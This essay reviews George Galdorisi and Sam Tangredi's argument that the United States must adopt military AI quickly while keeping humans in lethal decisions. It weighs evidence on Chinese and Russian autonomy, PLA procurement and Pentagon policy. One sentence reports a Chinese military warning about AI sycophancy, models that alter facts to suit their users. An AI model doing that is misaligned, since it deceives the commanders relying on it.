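# George Galdorisi on US–China competition in military artificial intelligence

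## Who George Galdorisi is and where he makes the argument

George Galdorisi is a retired United States Navy captain who writes about naval technology, uncrewed vessels and the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). He has made his case about AI and great-power rivalry mostly with Sam Tangredi, another retired navy captain. They argue that China and Russia are quickly putting AI into their armed forces, and that the United States has to do the same without letting machines decide whether to kill.

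Military AI includes software that sorts hours of surveillance video, programs that lay out options for a commander, navigation for boats with no crew, and weapons that can pick a target. In *Algorithms of Armageddon*, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) expect a greater gain from helping officers decide well under pressure than from the weapons, which public debate tends to focus on.

### Two retired captains

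Galdorisi graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1970 and spent thirty years as a naval aviator. He commanded two helicopter squadrons, the amphibious ship USS Cleveland and an amphibious squadron, then served five years as chief of staff of a carrier group. During that last tour he led the US delegation in talks with the Chinese navy. Judging by his dates of service, the talks took place around the late 1990s, long before China's State Council issued the 2017 AI plan that the 2021 paper quotes. They gave him first-hand experience with Chinese officers but offer little insight into Chinese AI, and the paper mentions them only in his biography.

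After leaving the service he became director of strategic assessments and technical futures at Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a Navy research laboratory in San Diego. In the 1980s the Office of Naval Research began a programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress), which used cognitive science to study how people make decisions when they are frightened, rushed or short of information. Scientists at the San Diego laboratory turned the findings into prototype displays, including one called the Knowledge Wall. Galdorisi and Tangredi call the test results promising but give no figures, and they name the laboratory as a leader of the current effort to do the same with AI. Galdorisi was therefore recommending a kind of product that his own employer builds, which is a reason to want outside evidence for the recommendation, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

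He also writes thrillers, including books in the revived *Tom Clancy's Op-Center* series. His non-fiction reflects this, using films and imagined battles to make his points.

Tangredi holds the Leidos Chair of Future Warfare Studies at the US Naval War College, where he is professor of national, naval and maritime strategy. He served thirty years as a surface warfare officer and strategic planner and has a doctorate in international relations.

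### The texts, from 2021 to 2026

Parts of the argument are older than the joint texts. In 2015 Galdorisi and Rachel Volner published "Keeping Humans in the Loop" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. Galdorisi's *Time for a Strategic Shift in U.S. Military Unmanned Systems* (2018) opens with the same quotation and the same first sentence as the 2021 joint paper. Much of the work is one argument revised for different audiences, which makes the body of work look larger than it is.

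Tangredi and Galdorisi's *AI at War* (2021), published that April, is a collection of essays on AI in naval warfare. Its stated aim is to give a balanced and practical account, and its contributors include Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and several admirals. According to Frank Hoffman's review of *AI at War* (2022), the nineteen chapters cover the obstacles as thoroughly as the promise. Nina Kollars, for instance, worries that AI designed from the top down would stifle sailors' improvising under fire. Adam Aycock and William Glenney examined the programs that beat people at chess, Go and poker and found them badly suited to war, where the rules shift and the enemy corrupts the data. They saw no existing system that would soon give a fleet commander a war-winning advantage. They reached that finding several years ago, and they wanted the Pentagon to start building proper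 military systems rather than give up. The volume is noticeably less enthusiastic about AI than what its editors wrote next.

The paper *Algorithms of Armageddon* followed on 3 June 2021, with the subtitle "What Happens When We Insert AI Into Our Military Weapons Systems?" In its forty pages, Galdorisi and Tangredi warn the armed forces that rivals are moving fast, and try to calm an American public that they think has learned about robots from *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They treat the public's fear as a practical obstacle, and cite Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, as an example of the harm it does. They want the debate to move from whether to put AI into weapons systems to how much, where and when. They also want the military to be completely open with the public about what it does.

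The two men then presented their case to other audiences. On 7 July a US Army website posted Galdorisi and Tangredi's *How Can the U.S. Army Effectively Leverage Leading-Edge Technologies* (2021), and the next day an Army podcast released an interview, The Convergence's *Algorithms of Armageddon with CAPT (Ret.) George Galdorisi* (2021). On 14 July they briefed the Patuxent Partnership, a group that brings defence organisations together. Galdorisi and Tangredi's slides for the *AI at War* webinar (2021) follow the paper closely, but in them the two men more bluntly ask the audience to help the Pentagon speed up its use of AI to stay ahead of rivals who already have it in military use.

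The fullest version of the argument is Galdorisi and Tangredi's book *Algorithms of Armageddon*, which the Naval Institute Press published on 12 March 2024. According to the publisher, it covers the technology, what China and Russia are doing with it, autonomous weapons and the laws of war, and whether AI could cause a global war. Galdorisi and Tangredi call for a national dialogue, but they want it to conclude that US forces should have the latest AI. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, noticed this double purpose in *Preparing Today for Tomorrow’s AI Wars*, where he observed that the book promises an impartial picture but also calls itself "a frightening polemic". One of the book's scenarios opens with an AI-initiated Chinese missile attack on American ships in the Pacific. In a 2026 review of the book, Ana P., a CIA analyst, found the second-to-last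 chapter the clearest. It urges a national conversation and warns that the United States will lose the race without a direct effort. The reviewer found other chapters disjointed because the book covers so much in so little space.

Galdorisi's solo articles from these years are narrower. In *The Navy Accelerates Its Innovation Journey*, a local newspaper column, Galdorisi (2023) adopted the view of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that innovation will decide the rivalry with China. *Uncrewed Maritime Vessels Must Leverage AI-Technologies* (Galdorisi, 2025) is about staffing and doesn't mention China. Uncrewed boats have needed several operators each, which offsets the savings, so Galdorisi wants enough AI on board for one person to run several boats.

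Galdorisi goes further in *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*, an article for AFCEA, a military communications association. He describes a 2025 demonstration for the US Joint Staff in which three uncrewed boats detected, classified and tracked mock enemy vessels. When one boat confirmed a contact, it messaged the others, and all three sped into formation to intercept. He concludes that "machine-directed action" against threats at sea is a strategic imperative. The article puts more emphasis than the 2021 paper on what machines do themselves. It doesn't contradict the assurance in that paper that operators will always be in the loop, because the boats it describes find and chase vessels but don't fire on them.

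His feature "Building the Navy-After-Next", which the Navy League of the United States (2026) ran in the April issue of its magazine *Seapower*, is about ship numbers. Galdorisi counts 280 American ships against China's 400 and goes through four plans for closing the gap:

- the Navy's current plan, with 381 crewed ships and a substantial number of uncrewed vessels
- a "hybrid fleet" of 350 crewed ships and 150 uncrewed
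- a "hedge fleet" that keeps crewed ships and robotic systems forward for quick use in a crisis
- the "Golden Fleet" that President Trump announced in late 2025

All four rely on uncrewed vessels because they cost less than crewed ships. A destroyer costs $2.2 billion, and paying the crew makes up 70% of a ship's lifetime operating cost.

The feature makes a stronger claim about China than the 2021 paper, which mentioned only rising chances of conflict. Explaining the Golden Fleet, Galdorisi calls it a stark reality that the Navy is too small for "a modern Pacific war that seems inevitable with China". The feature adds very little on autonomy. Galdorisi reports the Navy's interest in using uncrewed vessels to give carrier groups more firepower, but the feature doesn't cover an AI race or who would decide to fire.

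### Loops, autonomy and offsets

The argument depends on a few terms, and Galdorisi and Tangredi blame some of the dispute over military AI on loose wording. They classify machines by how a person can intervene while the machine is running. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's decision before continuing. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it acts by itself and no one can step in.

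The Patriot is a US Army missile battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles. If its radar picked up a fast object and its computer classed it as hostile, a battery with a human in the loop would show the crew the object and hold fire until someone ordered a launch. With a human on the loop, it would launch by itself unless an operator stopped it in the seconds available. With a human out of the loop, it would launch and the crew could not stop it.

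In 2003, Patriot batteries in automated mode mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within a week and a half, killing three aviators. Investigators concluded that a human on the loop should have been overseeing the batteries. The case also suggests that there can be little difference between having a human on the loop and having one out of the loop, because an operator who may intervene but has no time to think is not much of a safeguard. Catherine Batch's *Book Review* for the Australian Army attributes the same concern to the 2024 book.

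Under these definitions, autonomy describes a machine's relation to its controller, not its intelligence. A Patriot battery gains autonomy when its crew switches it to automatic fire, though its radar and software stay the same. A very capable program that studies a battle and recommends a course of action has little autonomy if it must then wait for its controller's answer. Galdorisi and Tangredi take this point from the defence analyst Paul Scharre and use it to distinguish more autonomy in weapons, which they favour, from autonomous weapons. The Pentagon directive they quote defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. A Patriot in automatic fire meets that definition even with a supervisor at the console, because it can shoot without the supervisor doing anything.

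The OODA loop is a different loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the idea from dogfights between American and Soviet-built jets in the Korean War. A pilot observes, orients (makes sense of what he sees), decides and acts, then repeats the cycle. The pilot who completes the cycle faster gains the advantage, because his opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed.

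Galdorisi and Tangredi apply this to commanders in general. They cite Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, who said in 2017 that the service had already invested heavily in observing and acting, and that AI could now help with orienting and deciding. Those two steps require judgment, so Galdorisi and Tangredi ask whether Americans are ready for machines that get inside their own side's decision cycle as well as the enemy's.

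Galdorisi and Tangredi want the United States to carry through the Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy makes up for a rival's strength by competing in an area where one's own side is better. In the 1950s the United States answered the Warsaw Pact's larger armies with battlefield nuclear weapons. From the late 1970s, once the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms, the United States turned to precision weapons and the sensors to guide them. China and Russia now have much of that technology too. The third offset, begun in 2014, is meant to give the United States a new lead through AI, autonomy and human-machine teaming, in which machines process data at speed and people judge and decide. Robert Work, who promoted the strategy at the Pentagon, held that only people should decide to use lethal force, but he also wanted machines that could protect American forces from attacks at machine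 speed, and these two aims conflict most obviously in missile defence.

### The argument in outline

The case has four premises and a conclusion. The 2021 paper contains the first three. The fourth, on treaties, is one of five points Gerstell quotes from the 2024 book, although he adds that its authors would prefer a global treaty if they could get one.

1. China and Russia are racing to field military AI.
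2. They may accept less human control over it than the United States does.
3. Combat now outruns unaided human judgment.
4. Treaties will not hold rivals back.
5. The United States must therefore adopt military AI quickly, while people keep the lethal decisions.

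## The claim that the United States is losing a military AI race

In their 2024 book, Galdorisi and Tangredi assert that "the United States is losing the AI arms race", a line quoted in Chris O'Flaherty's 2025 review for *The Naval Review*. Gerstell quotes a more cautious prediction from the book, that the United States will not be the leader in military AI "if current trends continue". So it is a little unclear whether they think the United States is already behind or only heading that way. The difference matters because most of their evidence concerns what rivals want to do.

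### Plans, a speech and a figure without a source

The 2021 paper relies mainly on three documents. The first is the 2017 AI plan from China's State Council, the country's cabinet. Galdorisi and Tangredi quote its calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for technology to move in both directions between civilian and military users. They also quote the plan's first step, which was to keep up with the world's advanced level, so the Chinese government probably thought it was behind.

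The second document is a September 2017 speech in which Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". The remark shows how highly he rated the technology, but it is not evidence of what the Russian army had.

The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, supplied better evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021). Jeffrey Edmonds and colleagues reviewed official statements and professional military writing and found that Russian security experts agreed that AI was essential to the armed forces' future success, and that the military was already concentrating on autonomy and on managing information for commanders. These findings are still mostly evidence of what the experts believed and where the military was heading.

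Galdorisi and Tangredi also write that China and Russia are investing "hundreds of billions" in AI, much of it to gain a military advantage. They give no source for the figure, don't divide it between the two countries and don't name a period. China's entire announced defence budget for 2021 was about $209 billion. The "hundreds of billions" may include civilian research and domestic surveillance, which they also mention, but then it can't be used to measure military AI.

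For the American side, they cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt and Robert Work. The commission reported in March 2021 that the United States could still defend itself without widespread AI, but would "almost certainly lose without it" in the future. This is a forecast, and it is not quite independent, because Work had promoted the Third Offset Strategy and contributed to *AI at War*.

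### Fusion in China, recruits in Russia

According to reviewers of the 2024 book, Galdorisi and Tangredi expect these rivals to move quickly, in China's case because of civil-military fusion, the policy of sharing technology between commercial companies and the armed forces. Batch writes that the book describes the Chinese state forcing companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to hand over their algorithms. In the United States, export controls, procurement rules and disclosure requirements keep commercial and military work further apart. Galdorisi and Tangredi also say that American firms have sold AI technology to China, which then reverse-engineered it for military use.

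In *Local Authors Explore Impact of AI in "Algorithms of Armageddon"*, a Coronado Times interview from shortly before the book came out, Galdorisi said that early deaths and other demographic troubles had shrunk Russia's pool of recruits and led it to use AI "to substitute for soldiers". The motive is believable, but it isn't evidence that the substitution works, and a country short of soldiers may well be short of engineers too.

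The Chinese mechanism is easier to check because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its contracts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), CSET's report, focuses on the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. These firms, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010, won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

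That partly supports Galdorisi and Tangredi. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes tied to the defence sector, and CSET could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused the newer firms' success. These firms were also bidding for work in the ordinary way, which is quite different from the state simply taking what it wants.

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, began as a hedge fund's side project and avoided state money to protect its ambitions abroad. War on the Rocks reported that by 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund, largely because it needed computing power. The Chinese state seems to be gaining influence over such companies, but in DeepSeek's case the chip shortage mattered more than orders from Beijing.

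### Why they think the United States lags

Galdorisi and Tangredi put much of the blame on public fear. Google left Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, after its employees protested in 2018. The two men find this especially worrying because, they write, Maven "had nothing to do with armed unmanned systems". That was true in a narrow sense, but the employees had a better basis for concern than *Terminator*, since armed forces use surveillance video to choose targets, among other things, and the Maven Smart System that Palantir now supplies is openly a targeting tool.

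Procurement is the next obstacle. The 2021 paper blames twenty years of constant operations, tight budgets and an "often-clunky" buying system. According to Batch, the book makes the more specific complaint that start-ups with leading technology can't win Pentagon contracts because the compliance rules suit large, established contractors. Galdorisi told The Coronado Times that people in the Pentagon talk about AI as something for the future, when there are "fairly easy algorithms" they could use now. The 2021 paper also suggests that the military may not know how to turn what its people need into a request that engineers can meet, in which case letting in more start-ups would solve only part of the problem.

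O'Flaherty also reports the book's claim that rivals develop AI faster partly because legal detail and moral consensus hold them back less. On this account, the United States will see the disadvantage of its own restraint only in a war against an equal, when it is too late to catch up. This part of the case is hard to test, because if the disadvantage shows up only in a major war, peacetime evidence cannot count against it.

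To address these complaints, Galdorisi and Tangredi want procurement rules that small firms can meet, less restrictive regulation and a large national effort. In the 2021 paper they also want the services to accept at some point that an uncrewed vehicle's hardware is good enough, and then focus on its software. Ana P. wanted more from the book on how the military and private industry could work together, a fair criticism because much of the argument depends on that cooperation.

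Gerstell thought the book's description of an ambivalent Silicon Valley was "a bit dated or at least exaggerated", even for a book written in 2023. By then, private investors were eager to fund companies that wanted to sell to the Pentagon, and larger firms had become less reluctant, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. The US government had returned to industrial policy, and the Pentagon was slowly reforming how it buys. Gerstell called these points quibbles and agreed with the book's general warning. They look more significant now, since Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the platform for commercial AI models that the Pentagon launched in December 2025.

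### Who is ahead, and in what

"Losing the race" could mean having worse models, spending less money, fielding fewer systems or using them less well. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the United States leads on some of these measures and trails on others.

The United States leads on models, though not by much. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. On cybersecurity, which is closer to military work, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable models and the leaders at six to seven months in October 2026. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released. But a lead of a few months does little for a navy that needs years to install new software. Probasco, Bresnick and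 McFaul similarly argue in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) that American companies' lead in the most advanced models doesn't mean the US military will be better at using AI.

Private spending also favours the United States. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American technology companies are spending more than $700 billion on data centres over 2025 and 2026. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was looking for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, which suggests that the gap affects the Chinese military. These figures don't measure military spending, and China doesn't publish a military AI budget to compare with the Pentagon's.

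The claim is strongest on fielded systems, or at least on how quickly China is trying to field them. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Many others were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying many low-cost projects to see what works.

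The same three researchers presented the findings to a wider audience in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), where they sound surer than in their longer, more careful study. They write that the PLA "is delivering", citing the drone swarms it is developing. The longer study includes no requests for major weapons systems, and the researchers say they can't tell which requests led to anything the PLA adopted. The study also complicates the complaint about American procurement, since many PLA requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, while the Pentagon has an office, the Defense Innovation Unit, that builds ties with start-ups.

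Undersea drones are the area where China looks most likely to be ahead. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told a congressional commission in February 2026 that China was testing two designs about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. He compared them with the largest American equivalent, Boeing's Orca, which is 26 metres long and has a range of 12,000 kilometres. Horowitz (2026) concluded in *China's Undersea Strategy* that, if the real vessels matched their published specifications, no other country was pursuing undersea autonomy at a comparable scale or speed. He said it was unclear whether they did.

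O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, reports that congressional auditors found the American Orca programme about five years behind schedule. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that Washington had repeatedly stopped and started its work on large undersea drones. Galdorisi and Tangredi say something similar about American procurement in general.

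The more alarming prospect is that China could track American submarines, which Horowitz regards as the greatest American advantage at sea. China's "Transparent Ocean" programme aims to link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and to use AI to combine their data. Horowitz found that the programme was still in research and prototyping. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) argues that the laws of physics still keep the seas far from transparent, which is a reason to doubt that the programme will succeed soon.

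Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, gave a newer warning in December 2026 about targeting on and above the surface. He said that over the past year China had brought AI into its "kill web", a network that passes data from many sensors to whichever weapon is best placed to fire, much faster than American officials had imagined (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds has access to secret intelligence, so his surprise deserves some weight. But he offered no details, and he was describing how fast China is improving, which doesn't show that it is ahead.

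Skill in using AI may matter more than any of these. Paul Scharre argued in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that AI spreads too quickly for a technical lead to last, so the advantage goes to the armed forces that adopt it best. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* takes the same view in 2026. On this measure the PLA has serious weaknesses. It has little combat experience, so it lacks much of the data needed to train military AI. China's leaders also distrust their own officers' judgment, as Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul explain in the Foreign Affairs essay, and the PLA may be tempted to use AI in place of it. If it does so because its officers are weak, it will probably also struggle to notice the AI's mistakes.

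The American advantage here is experience, which doesn't guarantee that AI will be useful aboard a ship. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick takes the perspective of a warship's executive officer (XO), its second-in-command. He calls the Pentagon's promises about AI largely irrelevant to that officer, who needs to know whether a system will work when the satellite link drops and whether sailors will trust it enough to use it while still thinking for themselves.

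### What the Pentagon has adopted since 2024

Galdorisi and Tangredi have got much of what they asked for. The defence law for 2026 included measures to cut delays and make commercial products easier to buy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a "wartime approach" to anything that delays AI. His under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, has said that the department historically used too little AI, nearly the same complaint Galdorisi makes. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, connect Michael's view with the department's 2026 AI strategy and its plan to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified and unclassified networks.

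The Pentagon is also extending GenAI.mil to its entire workforce of three million people, according to *Every Marine AI Warrior* (2026), a post on a defence blog. The post describes an order of 7 May 2026 that requires every marine to complete a 45-minute basic AI course by the end of the year. Figures like these show how many people have access to an AI model, but they are very little evidence of whether it makes a unit better at its job.

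The government's relations with AI companies remain uneven. In early 2026, after negotiations with Anthropic failed, the government declared the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred one of the leading American developers from government work. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul thought this was a mistake, because the Pentagon needs the labs' engineers as well as their software. Galdorisi and Tangredi were right to worry about the relationship, but the dispute doesn't fit their account of a reluctant industry very well, because the government shut the company out.

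### Whether "race" is the right word

Some analysts think it is a mistake to call the competition a race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small a part of defence budgets to count as an arms race in the usual sense. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so there is no single weapon to build first. He worried that belief in a race could push armed forces to field systems before testing them properly. Kahl, whose figures on computing power appear above, also rejects the idea of a race.

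Galdorisi and Tangredi make part of this objection themselves. In the 2021 paper they call an AI arms race a natural development, but on the next page they write that the United States, China and Russia differ in their immediate objectives, the risks they will take and the uses they want. Later evidence supports the point about differences. The PLA wants AI to predict social unrest and manipulate foreign opinion as well as help commanders, while many American decision-making tools focus on planning and managing forces. Analysts quoted in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) say that China is choosing its projects carefully and doesn't expect to match the United States soon.

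Still, the two countries do compete directly in some areas. If Chinese sensors could reliably find American submarines near Taiwan, the United States would have lost something important, however good its language models were. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul also found PLA requests that closely resemble American programmes, including the Pentagon's plan to buy thousands of cheap drones. They expect each side to keep answering the other's advances, so that any lead will be hard to gain and short-lived. Former defense secretary Mark Esper described a very different contest in testimony that Galdorisi and Tangredi quote with approval. He said that whoever masters AI first will dominate the battlefield "for many, many, many years".

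## The claim that China and Russia may accept less human control

In the 2021 paper, Galdorisi and Tangredi suggest that perhaps a greater concern than being overtaken in technology is that America's military rivals, all of them authoritarian, "may not be as committed to maintaining a 'human-in-the-loop' approach". They add that this appears to be especially true of Russia.

Because "as committed" means as committed as the United States, a fair test of the claim also has to cover American rules and conduct.

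### Two articles about Russia

One footnote supports the claim, citing two articles. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, wrote "Killer Robots From Russia Without Love" for Forbes in November 2018. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, wrote the other article, about robots in Russia's ground forces, for a US Army blog in February 2019. Both came out before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

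The two men cite nothing about China on this point. The passages they quote from the State Council's AI plan don't cover who would decide to fire. Their list of differences between the three powers includes how much autonomy each will allow AI systems, but they don't say which would allow the most.

The 2024 book by Galdorisi and Tangredi goes further. In O'Flaherty's account, it says rivals move quickly partly because they have looser legal and moral restraints. This claim drops the earlier "may" and is about how quickly a country can develop the technology, rather than who decides to fire. A country could skip legal reviews and buy AI in a hurry but still require an officer to approve every shot. O'Flaherty recommends the book but found that some of what it says about the laws of war doesn't match British teaching.

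### Surveillance, diplomacy and combat

"Less human control" could mean that a government uses AI to watch and restrict its own citizens, that its diplomats resist limits on autonomous weapons, or that its soldiers let weapons choose their own targets in battle. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

In the 2021 paper, Galdorisi and Tangredi write that China and Russia invest in AI partly to control their own citizens. O'Flaherty reports that by the end of the book, their biggest fear is that some people will use AI to control others. Their example is China's "social credit" scores, which they say automatically determine who may shop or travel. They warn that an occupying army could do the same with a little new code and a mobile phone for each person. Their description of China is exaggerated, since the best-known penalties, such as bans on buying plane tickets, come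 from court blacklists of people who ignored judgments.

Even an accurate account of Chinese surveillance would not show how the PLA uses its weapons. Surveillance gives officials more control over people, whereas an autonomous weapon takes a decision away from an officer. A government that tracks its citizens to avoid surprises might be especially reluctant to let a missile battery act without orders. Surveillance does build relevant skills, because software that can find a face in a crowd may also help to find a target, but this does not determine who gives the order to shoot.

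Diplomacy is also an unreliable guide to how much human control a military keeps. A government can speak in favour of a ban while developing the weapons it would prohibit. It can also reject every proposed limit while its soldiers still approve each strike because they don't trust the software.

### What the Chinese military says about commanders

Chinese military writing gives the claim little support. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan, searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces. Lim used keywords to count the articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, when AI was involved. The count rose from 45 in 2018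 to 153 in 2025, when it was about one in sixteen of the articles mentioning AI and related technology. The number of articles mentioning such technology grew a little more slowly, from 967 to 2,513.

These articles give mostly practical reasons. Lim found that they mention commanders and the battlefield far more often than party control, and that they argue only a person can bear responsibility for war. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes an article from New Year's Eve 2024. That article argued that AI works within preset limits and often lacks originality, while a commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses.

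Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found high hopes for AI in decision-making and uncrewed weapons, but also concern about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reported a later warning about models that alter facts to suit their users.

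This evidence calls for caution because PLA Daily prints only what the Commission authorises. Lim therefore treats the articles as evidence of an official commitment, not of what officers privately believe. The commitment is also looser than requiring a human in the loop. Some articles describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene, which would put them on the loop. The PLA's request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft fits that arrangement, but it does not show whether a person would approve each attack.

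China's position at the United Nations leaves even more room. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, calls it strategically ambiguous, with on-and-off support for some kind of international ban. The ambiguity comes largely from China's definition. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks in Geneva, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have five features at once:

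- they are lethal
- no person controls them at any stage of the attack
- no one can stop them after launch
- they kill indiscriminately
- they learn by themselves and develop beyond what people expected

This ban would not cover a drone that hunted and sank ships by itself but obeyed a recall signal. China could support such a treaty and still build most of the autonomous weapons a military would want.

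### Distrust of officers could work either way

China's leaders distrust their own officers, but it is hard to predict whether that makes them more or less willing to give machines autonomy. A party that wants every important decision to pass through its own hierarchy has a reason to forbid machines to act without orders. It can promote an officer, jail him or put a political commissar beside him, but it can't control software in these ways. But a leader who fears disloyal or incompetent officers may prefer software because it has no ambitions. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul lean towards this second view.

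Lim adds evidence from the purges. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience. Only two members of the Central Military Commission remained, China's leader Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to make up for the damage.

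The purges are strong evidence of distrust but weak evidence that China will let machines make lethal decisions. The tools most likely to replace an experienced officer are planning aids, and a person still has to act on their advice. If that person is Xi or one of his personal staff, humans keep control, but it moves up to people who know less about war.

That would bring its own dangers. Lim points out that frightened officers may exaggerate how ready their units are, and planning software would then rely on false reports. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those for tracking submarines, would be less affected.

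### Russia's statements and its drones

Galdorisi and Tangredi have a better case on Russia, though much of the evidence came after they wrote. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who, during a UN debate in May 2023, acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control, then said, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." The diplomat was openly saying that Russia is less committed to human control, at least as a diplomatic position.

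The record from Ukraine is less clear. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that Russia, free of the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries accept, has come closest to full autonomy with its V2U drone. They also write that no one has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike without help. But they later state that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These last two statements are hard to reconcile, and until they are, the V2U can't settle whether Russia accepts less human control.

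Bondar and Mande write that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike, by contrast, involves three to six people for a single drone, including a commander who decides whether to attack. If so, most of these strikes still have a human in the loop.

Jamming probably pushes the Russian and Ukrainian armies towards autonomy more than authoritarian government does. Most drones drift off course or crash when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, so each side wants drones that can complete their missions without one. Ukraine is a democracy, and its forces already routinely use software that recognises targets and helps drones navigate. Russia may be willing to accept less human control, but its military incentive is much the same.

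### The United States under the same test

The American standard is looser than Galdorisi and Tangredi suggest. They present Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as a way to ensure that humans stay in the OODA loop, but it requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that finds and attacks targets without further approval has no human in the loop by Galdorisi and Tangredi's own definition, yet an officer could arguably meet the directive's standard by choosing an area, a time and a type of target before launching it.

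The Department of Defense reissued the policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. It sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities, told reporters that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The 2023 version of the policy was still the latest in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it for Congress. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy and ordered annual reviews after that. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted the memorandum's aim, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and warned against any revision that shortened testing or weakened human judgment. The update was still pending in late July,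 when Tan (2026) argued for modest changes to the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

The Pentagon has meanwhile been reorganising for more autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials were working to establish the command, which Defense Secretary Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

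Congress has considered firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and describes a draft defence bill that would supply one. The draft, which a Senate committee finished in June, would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or shut it down. The military would keep records of how the weapon selected its targets, and no AI could decide to launch a nuclear weapon. For conventional weapons, these rules describe a human on the loop. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

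The United States has moved closer to Russia diplomatically. *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that both countries opposed two UN resolutions in late 2025 that called for more scrutiny of the risks of military AI. China abstained on the 2025 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

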